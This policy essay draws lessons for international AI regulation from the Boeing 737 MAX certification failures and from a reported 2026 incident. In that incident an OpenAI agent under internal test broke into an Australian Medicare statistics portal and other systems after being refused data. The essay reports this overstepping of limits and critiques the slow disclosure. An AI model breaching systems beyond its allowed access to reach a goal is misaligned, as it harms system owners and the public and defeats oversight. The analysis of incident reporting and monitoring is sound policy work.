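The Boeing 737 MAX shows how recognition can fail. One of these aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees. Regulators elsewhere had largely relied on the FAA's certification. An international review later found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

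Foreign regulators relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing. The same could easily happen in AI if an institute accepted a developer's own test results and nine other countries then accepted the institute's report. Every shared report should therefore state which tests the institute ran itself and which results came from the developer.

Countries should also keep the right to stop relying on a foreign approval. After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did, and Europe's regulator did its own review before letting the aircraft fly there again. A government that had promised to accept every foreign approval could not have done this. In AI, countries could recognise each other's measurements while deciding for themselves whether a model is acceptable.

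The 737 MAX case supports repeating the checks on new features that could cause a disaster, but not every check. Flying is very safe overall, even though regulators routinely rely on one another, and repeating every check on every aircraft would be enormously expensive. For AI, this means countries should independently repeat tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, but could usually accept one another's results on routine tests, such as those of mathematical ability.

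### The Australian Medicare incident

In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the agent had also accessed three other systems. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* names the organisations that may have been affected, two of which belonged to Australian states.

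Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | At least 29 |
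| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate | 4 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it | 4 |

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The company did need to check what had happened, but it could have sent a short warning first and a full report later. Services Australia confirmed the weakness four days after its staff saw the email, partly because it had direct access to its own system. In the meantime, the portal may have stayed open to anyone else who found the same weakness.

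OpenAI should have warned the Australian Signals Directorate and the security staff of every affected organisation by 15 August, within 72 hours of recording the incident. New York's new law sets the same limit for reports to the state. Even under California's usual 15-day limit, a report would have been due by 27 August. Neither law required OpenAI to tell Australia, so a foreign government needs its own reporting requirement for companies.

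The Signals Directorate is a better first contact than the AI Safety Institute, because the most urgent job was to close the hole and look for other intrusions. On the same day, the directorate should have told the institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who could have informed the prime minister's office. The institute could then have asked OpenAI why the agent ignored its limits and whether other models might do the same. Answering those questions about the model takes different expertise from dealing with the portal.

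OpenAI should also have told the American federal centre by 15 August, since an American company controlled the agent. Once Services Australia had closed the hole, Australia's institute could have warned the other members of the International Network. The public could probably have learned of the breach by the end of August, more than three weeks before the prime minister disclosed it.

The method of contact mattered too. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where the email went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff then waited until after the weekend to begin checking the weakness. Services Australia has a security operations centre that operates 24 hours a day, so a telephone call to the right number would probably have got a faster response. The news took nine days to reach the AI Safety Institute. A legal deadline for companies would not have shortened that delay,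 so the government needs its own rule about which agency tells the others and how quickly.

In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, including one to consider compulsory AI safety reporting with deadlines. Under the government's plans, a new regulator would enforce the rules and the AI Safety Institute would test models. This division is sensible because the institute could concentrate on technical questions and leave penalties to the regulator. OpenAI has told Australia's parliamentary inquiry that it would support compulsory reporting, according to Xinhua.

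The parliamentary committee also wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, as Piper Alderman explains. Regulators could still penalise a company based on their own investigation. This should make companies more willing to report early, when they know least and their lawyers are most worried. But a regulator might then have to show that its evidence did not come from the company's report, which could be difficult if it first learned of the problem from that report.

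Responsibility for referring possible crimes to the police should also be clear. According to Information Age, the Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. An affected agency should have to decide promptly whether to refer such a case.

None of these changes would have helped much during the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. The company found it only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and the Australian government had not noticed it either. The prime minister said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Two years earlier, auditors had rated Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", as GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant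 cyber incident* (2024) reported. Better detection has to start at the lowest levels, where the company can monitor its agents and the government agency its portal. OpenAI says it has since added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model misuses the internet.
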